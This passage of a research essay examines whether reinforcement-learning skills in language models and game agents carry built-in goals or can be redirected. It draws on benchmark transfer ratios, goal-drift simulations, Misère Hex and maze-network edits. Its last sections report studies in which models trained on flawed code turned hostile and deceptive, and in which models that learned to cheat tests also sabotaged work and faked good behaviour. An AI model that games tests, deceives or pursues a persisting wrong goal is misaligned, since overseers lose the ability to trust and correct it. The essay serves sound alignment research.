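| Programming problems written by people | Outside | Inside |
| Mathematics | Outside | Outside |
| Law, medicine, finance and checking claims against tables | Not tested | Outside |

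Both teams count mathematics as out-of-domain, and both found that the 7-billion-parameter model got better at it. Hu and colleagues' scores on all nine out-of-domain benchmarks are below, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.4 | 80.1 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 22.8 | 76.1 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 14.1 | 36.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 49.6 | 66.2 |
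| MedQA (medicine) | 23.3 | 39.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | 58.0 | 50.4 |
| LegalBench (law) | 61.7 | 17.5 |

Six of the nine scores rose, and the unweighted average change is a gain of 14 points. Hu and colleagues report a loss because they weight each benchmark by its number of questions. No score except LegalBench's fell by more than 7.6 points, so LegalBench must carry at least 43 per cent of the weight. The evidence that this model got worse outside its domain therefore comes mostly from one legal benchmark. Many LegalBench questions require only a yes or no, so the model's score of 17.5 probably reflects unreadable answers more than bad legal reasoning.

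The gains are no more trustworthy than the loss. Hu and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter model, before further training, at 0.5 per cent on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, but Zhao and colleagues measured the same model at 69.3 per cent on a version of MBPP with stricter tests. Hu and colleagues generally avoided models that had only been pretrained, because such models may not follow instructions, but they made an exception for these. Most of the 30-point gain inside the domain probably comes from the model learning to answer in a usable form.

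Across the three sizes, Hu and colleagues' figures give ratios of −0.41, −0.77 and 0.97. The −0.41 is meaningless because the 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.27 points inside its domain, although Zhao and colleagues found a gain of 3.7 on code. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored below 8 per cent on every legal, medical, financial and table benchmark, much worse than guessing, so the 0.97 is weak evidence of almost perfect transfer.

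Hu and colleagues conclude more generally that larger models don't transfer better. Averaged over pairs of smaller and larger models, the larger model's gain was 9.56 points higher inside the training domain and 7.98 points higher outside it. But half of the pairs come from these three Absolute Zero models, and another compares a Llama model with a Qwen one. In the two remaining pairs, the larger model did worse than the smaller one outside the training domain. Inside the domain, it either gained less than a point or its score fell, so it had hardly any new skill to transfer.

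### Mathematics training from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied the widest range of model sizes, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained both pretrained and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and ran each configuration three times. Unlike the Absolute Zero models, these all practised on the same problems.

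On 500 held-out mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers fell as a power of the amount of training data, D:

error = constant × D^(−k), where k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

Here N is the number of parameters, K is the upper limit on the learning rate k, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit. In one fit for the pretrained models, K is 0.135 and N₀ is 11.5 billion. This makes k about 0.051 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.116 for the 72-billion-parameter one, so doubling the data removes 3.5 per cent of the smaller model's errors and nearly 8 per cent of the larger model's.

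Larger models therefore learned more from the same problems, with diminishing returns beyond 32 billion parameters. If they were learning to reason better in general, their errors should also have fallen faster in other subjects. Tan and colleagues found that gains carried over to other mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions. But scores on programming and science barely changed at any size, and scores on logic puzzles got worse in the larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters. Because there was so little gain outside mathematics compared with the gain within it, the transfer ratio stayed near zero at every size.

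The flat programming and science results are weaker evidence than they look. The programming test was HumanEval, an old and fairly easy test. Zhao and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 73 per cent on a stricter version before the additional training, so the larger models may have had little left to gain. The science questions depend heavily on knowledge. With only 164 programming problems and 200 science questions, a true gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 10.9 points on a harder programming test after similar training.

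The results on logic puzzles are harder for the engine view to explain. In these "zebra" puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and what job each person has. The question contains everything the solver needs, and the main difficulty is keeping track of the constraints. If learning mathematics had improved a general reasoning engine, the models should have improved at these puzzles too, and the models that learned the most mathematics should have improved the most.

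Formatting might explain the decline. The puzzle prompt asks for a table in a specific computer-readable layout, while the training rewarded a single boxed answer, so the models may have solved some puzzles but lost marks for the layout. The decline was also largest at 14 billion parameters rather than 72 billion, so it doesn't grow steadily with size. Even so, the result modestly favours shared heuristics over a general reasoning engine, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

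These trained models would suit a better test. Researchers could give models of every size a few thousand self-contained problems from distant subjects, accept answers in any readable format, and subtract the gain of a control model rewarded only for format. This would take much less compute than training a new set of models.

### A ratio that falls from 3.1 to 1.5

*Where and What to Reward?* trained two sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics in the same way. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 25.6 points on AlpacaEval, the test of conversation, and 8.2 on MATH500, or 3.1 AlpacaEval points for each MATH500 point. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 21.4 and 14.0, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio halved as the model doubled in size, which seems to count against a general reasoning engine.

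But whether transfer grows or shrinks with model size depends on the outside test. Each ratio below is a model's gain on an outside test divided by its gain on MATH500.

| Outside test | Ratio at 4 billion | Ratio at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
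| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The ratio falls on three tests and rises on two. The apparent fall on MBPP depends on one scoring decision. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model often wrote the code for a line break as literal characters, so its programs could not run. The researchers repaired 239 of its answers, which raised its score from 9.8 to 43.1 per cent. Without that repair, the ratio at 8 billion parameters would be about 4, a large rise instead of a fall.

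The denominator is just as fragile. The untrained 8-billion model scored lower on MATH500 than the 4-billion one, 68.4 against 71.6. If the larger model had also started at 71.6 and its final score had been unchanged, its ratio on AlpacaEval would be 2.0 instead of 1.5. The ratio also depends on which model judges the conversations. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the trained 4-billion model only 8.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, so by that judge its ratio can't be above 1.1, even if the untrained model scored zero.

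Random variation between training runs, roughly two points in the earlier results, is too small to reverse the fall on AlpacaEval. The larger problem is that with only two model sizes, we can't tell whether a difference is a trend or a peculiarity of one base model. Both base models here have obvious peculiarities, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Worked examples borrowed from another subject

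Larger models seem better at using a pattern from one subject in another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, put worked examples of one kind of problem into the prompt and then asked a question of a different kind. For instance, the model might read several deductive proofs and then work out the order of some objects from a list of clues. The study involved no training.

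The table shows how much borrowed examples changed the scores of three sizes of Gemma 3 on the ordering puzzles. The researchers chose the examples either by similarity of meaning or by shared words.

| Borrowed examples | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, chosen by meaning | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| Proofs, chosen by shared words | −19.3 | −6.0 | +9.3 |
| School mathematics, chosen by meaning | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |

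A ceiling effect can't explain this rise, because the largest model started with the highest score and so had the least room to improve. It got 77.7 per cent of the puzzles right without examples, and well-chosen proofs removed more than half of its remaining errors. Such proofs removed only about 1 per cent of the smallest model's errors. Examples that only shared words with the puzzle made the smallest model much less accurate but still helped the largest.

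Liu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before it can use examples from another subject. They also looked at puzzles that the largest model solved only with help. In one puzzle, the model skipped a link in a chain of comparisons when it worked unaided, but filled in the link after reading a proof with a similar chain.

This fits a general engine that must be prompted to work carefully, and equally a large store of habits from which a proof triggers the right one. On either view, it suggests that mathematics training helps larger models more in other subjects. Researchers could check how much of that gain comes from prompting alone by giving worked mathematics examples to a model of each size before its mathematics training and comparing it with the trained version. If the examples alone produced most of the gain in other subjects, the growth with size would come mainly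 from what the larger models had already learned in pretraining.

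## Whether the same skill can be pointed at a new objective

The experiments so far changed the model size, the subject or the format, but hardly any changed the objective. A mechanism that works on many subjects can still have its goal built in, so wide transfer can't show whether the goal is a separate input. To find out, researchers have to keep the problems the same and change what counts as success.

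Suppose training has made a model good at multiple-choice physics questions, and a teacher asks it for the wrong option that would tempt the most students. This takes much of the same skill, since the model has to solve the problem and see where a student would slip. If training strengthened a general reasoning engine, the model should be better at this new task without further training. If training strengthened habits with aims built into them, most of the improvement should disappear on the new task until someone retrains the model, or the model should still follow the old aim and pick the correct option.

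The new objective also has to be hard. Asking for any wrong answer to a four-option question would be a useless test, because a model with no physics ability would succeed three times in four by guessing.

### How much of the gain survives

A simple measure is the *retained gain*, which compares the trained model with its base model under both goals:

retained gain = (trained score − base score, new goal) / (trained score − base score, old goal)

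The figures below are invented.

| | Base, old goal | Trained, old goal | Base, new goal | Trained, new goal | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the skill survives | 40 | 70 | 35 | 59 | 24/30 = 0.8 |
| Most of the skill is lost | 40 | 70 | 35 | 41 | 6/30 = 0.2 |

The engine hypothesis predicts a retained gain of something like 0.8, while shared heuristics with built-in aims predict something like 0.2. If each score is based on 400 questions, each gain has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the retained gain would be roughly 0.6 to 1 in the first case and 0 to 0.4 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so an experiment of ordinary size could distinguish the two hypotheses.

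The ratio has the same weaknesses as the transfer ratio. In particular, if the base model can't follow the new instruction, ordinary instruction-following will look like retained skill. A high ratio also wouldn't show that the skill is broad, because Wentworth's remark about heuristics implies that habits confined to physics could still serve many goals within physics.

A low score can also be ambiguous. The model might be able to find the tempting wrong answer but give the right one anyway, because training rewarded accuracy. If a few dozen examples of the new task raise the score immediately, the model probably still had the skill but was following its old objective.

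The bigger difficulty is that following a new goal may itself be a trained habit. Developers reward chat models for following thousands of different instructions, such as requests to shorten a letter, argue the other side or explain something to a child. A model that has only habits could learn to use a different set for each kind of request. Both hypotheses therefore make roughly the same prediction, that a commercial model will switch smoothly to a familiar objective. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing an objective so odd that nobody is likely to have trained the model on it, or by changing the goal without a prompt.

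### Goals changed by an instruction

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their existing skills for a goal stated in the prompt. (Rohin Shah, who doubted that anyone could redirect an AI's search, is one of the authors.) Their measure resembles retained gain:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random choices) / (score with full use of the model's skills − score from random choices)

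In one task, the model is given up to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by 10 per cent. To estimate how tall the towers would be if the model fully used its skills, the researchers first tested how accurately it could find a block's height when that was its only task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, full use of that accuracy would give 17.4 cm, and the model's towers averaged 16.8 cm, the model would have gained 1.8 cm over random towers out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness would be 0.75.

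Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went on building without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still didn't use its skills fully.

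A skill that weakens when it has to serve a larger goal looks more like a habit than part of a general reasoning engine. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. They also had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses, much as Qwen did in the axolotl example. So the study's method is more useful here than its results.

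Two studies of a simulated investment fund tested whether models change goals when they should. In one (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report*), the prompt told the model to pursue a temporary goal, such as profit, and then return to its main goal, such as low emissions. All four models kept serving the temporary goal to some extent afterwards, for example by not selling the stocks they had bought for it. They did this more when the temporary phase was longer.

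In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) completely reversed the goal given to newer models. Each model maximised profit for 15 simulated quarters. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the conversation) so that the goal for the next 10 was to minimise emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched on usually changed goals.

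The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely, as one would expect if the goal is an input. When they failed, they may not have noticed that the instructions at the top had changed, because nothing in the conversation pointed out the change. That would also explain why thinking helped Claude. In both studies, the old goal came from the prompt and the model's own earlier trades, so its persistence isn't evidence that training instilled it.

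Neither study could measure retained gain, because neither objective takes much skill. The model can look up companies' emissions and buy stock in the one with the lower figure. Switching from one easy goal to another shows that a model follows instructions, which developers train it to do.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, move one square at a time through a maze drawn in text, a task that needs some planning. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start with the destination, made no statistically significant difference to performance. This shows that the model can head for a destination wherever the prompt puts it, but the objective was always to reach the destination.

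In the more revealing test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the destination every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, whereas a model with no preference would have done so about half the time.

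This looks like the influence of an old aim. Keys are worth collecting in nearly every game and story that has them, so the habit could easily come from pretraining. But it did little harm. The model still reached the destination in 98.9 per cent of runs with the useless key and no door, and the small drop in success in the two-route maze could be chance. The results fit a planner with a few distracting habits better than a set of habits with no planner. Without the base model's results, though, we can't tell what reinforcement learning contributed.

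An older experiment came closer to testing an objective that nobody had trained models to pursue. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) gave models examples of players trying to maximise their own payoff, then asked the models to maximise "daxity", an invented word for the player's payoff minus the opponent's. If one move gives the player 5 and the opponent 6, and another gives them 4 and 1, the first has the higher payoff but the second has the higher daxity (3 against −1). The paper describes the results as promising for models that receive worked examples of strategic reasoning in the prompt. These models predate reasoning models, and subtracting one payoff from another is an easy adjustment, but it is still a good design to copy because it tests an invented objective while the prompt contains examples of the old one.

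The same design would work with a harder game. Researchers could train a language model to win, then tell it to lose to an opponent that is also trying to lose, and compare it with its base model. Nobody seems to have published a result of this kind for a reasoning model, but one exists for much smaller networks.

### Playing to lose at Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In Misère Hex, whoever makes the connection loses. The board and the legal moves are identical, so only the objective changes.

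In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues trained small networks for 20 hours on each version. Each network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a separate search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. They then tested networks trained on ordinary Hex by having them play Misère Hex against a network trained on that game, first with no further training and then after 20 hours of practice at the new game. In a separate run, they reset the network's final layers before that practice. The table gives the percentage of games won on an 11 × 11 Misère board.

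| Board used for ordinary Hex | No further training | After 20 more hours | After 20 more hours, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0 | 57 | 87 |
| 9 × 9 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| 11 × 11 | 0 | 98 | 93 |
| 13 × 13 | 0 | 57 | 73 |
| 19 × 19 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

At first, none of the networks won a game, even though each was paired with a general search that works for any game and used the new rules. The search relied on the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and the network was still evaluating them for the old objective. The experiment bears out Shah's worry, which the Stockfish example also illustrates, that a general search can be nearly useless when the heuristics guiding it are specific to the old goal.

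The zero win rates don't prove that all the skill was lost, because the opponent had trained on Misère Hex for 20 hours and an untrained network would presumably have lost every game too. Measuring any retained skill would require an opponent that an untrained network could sometimes beat.

Reversing the winning condition also changes more than the objective. *An Investigation of Partizan Misere Games* (2010) studies games in which the last player able to move normally wins, and notes that a position's outcome under the reversed rule isn't simply the opposite of its usual outcome. Some standard strategies stop working. In certain games, the second player can normally win by copying every move, because this guarantees the last move, but under the reversed rule the last move loses. Even a perfectly general reasoner would therefore have to work out new tactics, and its retained gain could fall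 below 1 for reasons unrelated to built-in aims.

The results are much better after retraining. The network from the 11 × 11 board won 98 per cent of its games against the one trained only on Misère Hex, and still won 93 per cent when the researchers had reset its final layers. Those layers turn the network's representation of the board into moves and estimates, so most of what helped must have been in the representation, such as which stones connect to which. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) likewise says the learned features may still be useful between the two games, although the suggested moves and estimates transfer badly. This fits the position between the two hypotheses, in which much of what a system learns about a domain can serve any goal in that domain, but the last steps are specific to one goal.

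The comparison isn't quite fair, since the transferred networks had 40 hours of training in total and their opponent had 20. A second Misère network trained for 40 hours would have been the right control. However, the extra hours can't fully explain the result, because the network from the 19 × 19 board also had 40 and won only 3 per cent of its games. That network did have less practice in its first 20 hours, because games on a large board are slower. These networks have about 220,000 parameters and weren't trained on text, so the results may not carry over to language models.

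### How quickly a skill returns under a new reward

Retraining is a weaker test than an instruction because both hypotheses allow a trained model to learn faster than its base model, whether it needs only a new goal for its engine or new triggers for its habits. The amount of training required distinguishes the two. If the base model needs 1,000 training steps to reach a certain score under the new reward and the trained model needs 10, the skill was probably intact. If the trained model needs 700, it had to relearn most of the skill.

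The closest result for language models comes from Yin and colleagues. Their model trained on mathematics and then chat scored lower on AlpacaEval than one trained on chat alone, and it had no visible head start. However, the task changed along with the reward, so this tested transfer more than redirection.

*ASPECT* (2026) includes a clearer example with small game-playing agents. One agent had learned to fetch a red ball. In a new task, it had to fetch a purple box, with the red ball present as a distraction. It picked up the ball 72% of the time on average and never the box. After 50,000 further training steps, it fetched the box 34% of the time. The paper's own method uses a language model to present the new scene in terms of the old task, without training the agent further. With this method, the agent fetched the box 90% of the time.

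So the agent could still find its way to an object and pick it up, but it could receive a new target only through what it saw. The goal was built in, as we would expect from shared heuristics, yet the agent could use nearly all its skill on a new target once something translated that target into the old one. An agent can evidently score low under a new instruction and still have a good deal of reusable skill.

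For language models, some mathematics suggests that training on old rewards can reveal how a model would behave under a new one. *PoEM* (2026) starts from the fact that if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the ideal model for it is a combination of the models trained on the old ones. Suppose reward 1 is for accuracy and reward 2 is for politeness, and the new reward is a times the first plus b times the second. If each training run carries the same penalty for drifting from the base model, then

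log π(new) = log π(base) + a × [log π(1) − log π(base)] + b × [log π(2) − log π(base)] + constant

where π is the probability that each model gives to a response. The terms in brackets measure how much each reward made the response more or less likely. With only one old reward and a = −1, the formula gives the model for the opposite reward. If the base model gives two responses 50 per cent each and training raises the first to 80, the model for the opposite reward gives the first 20.

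*PoEM* reports that the combination often works approximately even when the new reward isn't a weighted sum of the old ones. This makes a language model's objective look more adjustable than the fetching agent's. But like successor features, the method can't handle a new goal that has nothing in common with the old rewards. It also blends the outputs of several trained models, which could work equally well whether each contained a reasoning engine or a collection of habits.

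### Changing the goal inside the network

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes editing an AI's goal directly rather than through prompts or rewards. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then find its general-purpose search, the part that takes in a goal and returns a plan, and rewire the search to take that concept as its goal. Only the outermost goal would change, and the search could still set itself subproblems.

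The proposal assumes that the AI has a recognisable concept of the target and contains a search that accepts new targets. Wentworth also warns that someone still has to choose a good target, and that the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence. If the method worked, though, developers would set the AI's goal themselves, which would remove the problem of it learning a different goal from the one they trained for.

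Shah asked why training wouldn't already have fixed the search permanently on reward, if fixing it on one goal doesn't make an AI less capable. The search then wouldn't readily accept a new goal. Wentworth again replied that subproblems require the search to keep accepting new goals. Another commenter expected a redirected system to work, but badly. They thought specialised heuristics multiply a system's speed, so an AI that lost them would fall far behind rivals that kept theirs. Wentworth expects retained gain to be near 1, while the commenter expects it to be much nearer 0.

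Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) carried out a small version of the edit in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They used the 3.5-million-parameter cheese-finding network described earlier. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, that track where the cheese is. They then chose another part of the maze and set the single number for that location to a high value in one channel. The network often went there instead of to the cheese.

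The researchers tested whether the channels carry the cheese's location by replacing their contents with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the crucial junction changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's location, and a little other information.

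The edits gave only partial control. The network sometimes ignored the edited location, and it was harder to steer the further the target lay from the path to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training. On small mazes, when all eleven channels were edited, the average probability of each step along the direct path to the target was 0.695. At that rate, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is about 3 per cent (0.695¹⁰), although the network could still reach the target by a roundabout route. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit.

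The edit may also have changed the network's information about where the cheese is, rather than its objective. A network with a fixed objective of reaching cheese would behave the same way if it were given the wrong location. Similarly, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting a "cheese vector", a steering vector made from the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The experiment shows that the destination is an adjustable input, like the address in a car's route planner. Showing that the objective is adjustable too would take a different edit, perhaps one that made the network avoid cheese or take the longest route to it.

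Two studies of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, provide better evidence that reinforcement learning can build something like a search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how one network plans, although nobody designed a planner into it. Some of its channels hold the directions in which it will push each box. Learned connections extend these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can form.

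*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded plans of this kind from a Sokoban agent's activations and found signs that the agent considers variations on a plan before choosing one. Together, these results weaken Vendrov's suggestion that training would produce only a diffuse bundle of heuristics, at least for puzzles with few shortcuts.

These results are much weaker evidence about new objectives. The marked squares differ from level to level, so the planner can handle new destinations, but the aim is always to get boxes onto them. Because the planner builds its plans backwards from the marked squares, researchers know where to intervene. They could insert a false target there and check whether the planner builds a sensible plan back from it, then try a different kind of objective, such as keeping every box away from the walls.

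### Skill that survives when the aim goes wrong

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new circumstances but pursues the wrong target. Langosco and colleagues trained the best-known examples, the coin-fetching agent mentioned in the first section and the maze network. On the engine reading, the agents learned a general ability to navigate, and their goal was a separate setting that took the wrong value. On the heuristics reading, they learned a habit of going to a certain place, in which the skill and the aim are the same thing.

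The original observation doesn't distinguish between these readings, because nobody gave the agents a new goal. They chose the wrong goal themselves and showed that they could reach it. That is enough for Soares's argument, but it doesn't show that they could have accepted another goal.

The follow-up work on the maze network modestly favours the heuristics reading. The network reached the cheese in 71 per cent of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. If it had a single wrong goal, such as reaching that corner, it should have gone there nearly every time. It was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggered a habit of going to it. The network was also less able to use its skill to reach destinations far from the familiar route. All of this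 evidence comes from small game-playing networks, which take no instructions and had no earlier training on human text.

*Emergent misalignment* is the opposite case, in which narrow training shifts a model's aims across many subjects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws made it hostile or deceptive in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions.

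If the model relies on shared heuristics, it may have learned a habit with a built-in aim, something like "harm the user without telling them", which then spread to other subjects. If it has a general reasoning engine, the training on code may have changed a single general setting for what the model is trying to do, one that it uses in every subject.

The most useful control used the same flawed code, but in each example the user requested it for a computer security class. This training didn't produce the hostile behaviour. The skill of writing flawed code was the same in both cases, so it can't have produced the bad aims alone. The purpose implied by the examples made the difference. This favours some separation between skills and aims, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 or 2, and it counts strongly against habits whose aims apply only in the subject where the model learned them.

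Betley and colleagues trained their models by imitation, but researchers at Anthropic later found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They first showed a model documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it on real programming tasks where it could cheat the tests. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to sabotage work and fake good behaviour. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Again, the model learned the same skill with different aims, depending on what the training implied about the skill's purpose.

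The evidence for an engine would be much stronger if these studies had measured how well the models pursued their new aims. Hostile replies in conversation don't show that a model could use its full ability in mathematics or planning to do harm. The controls show that different training can pair the same skill with different aims, but redirectability requires a skill the model already has to serve a new goal.
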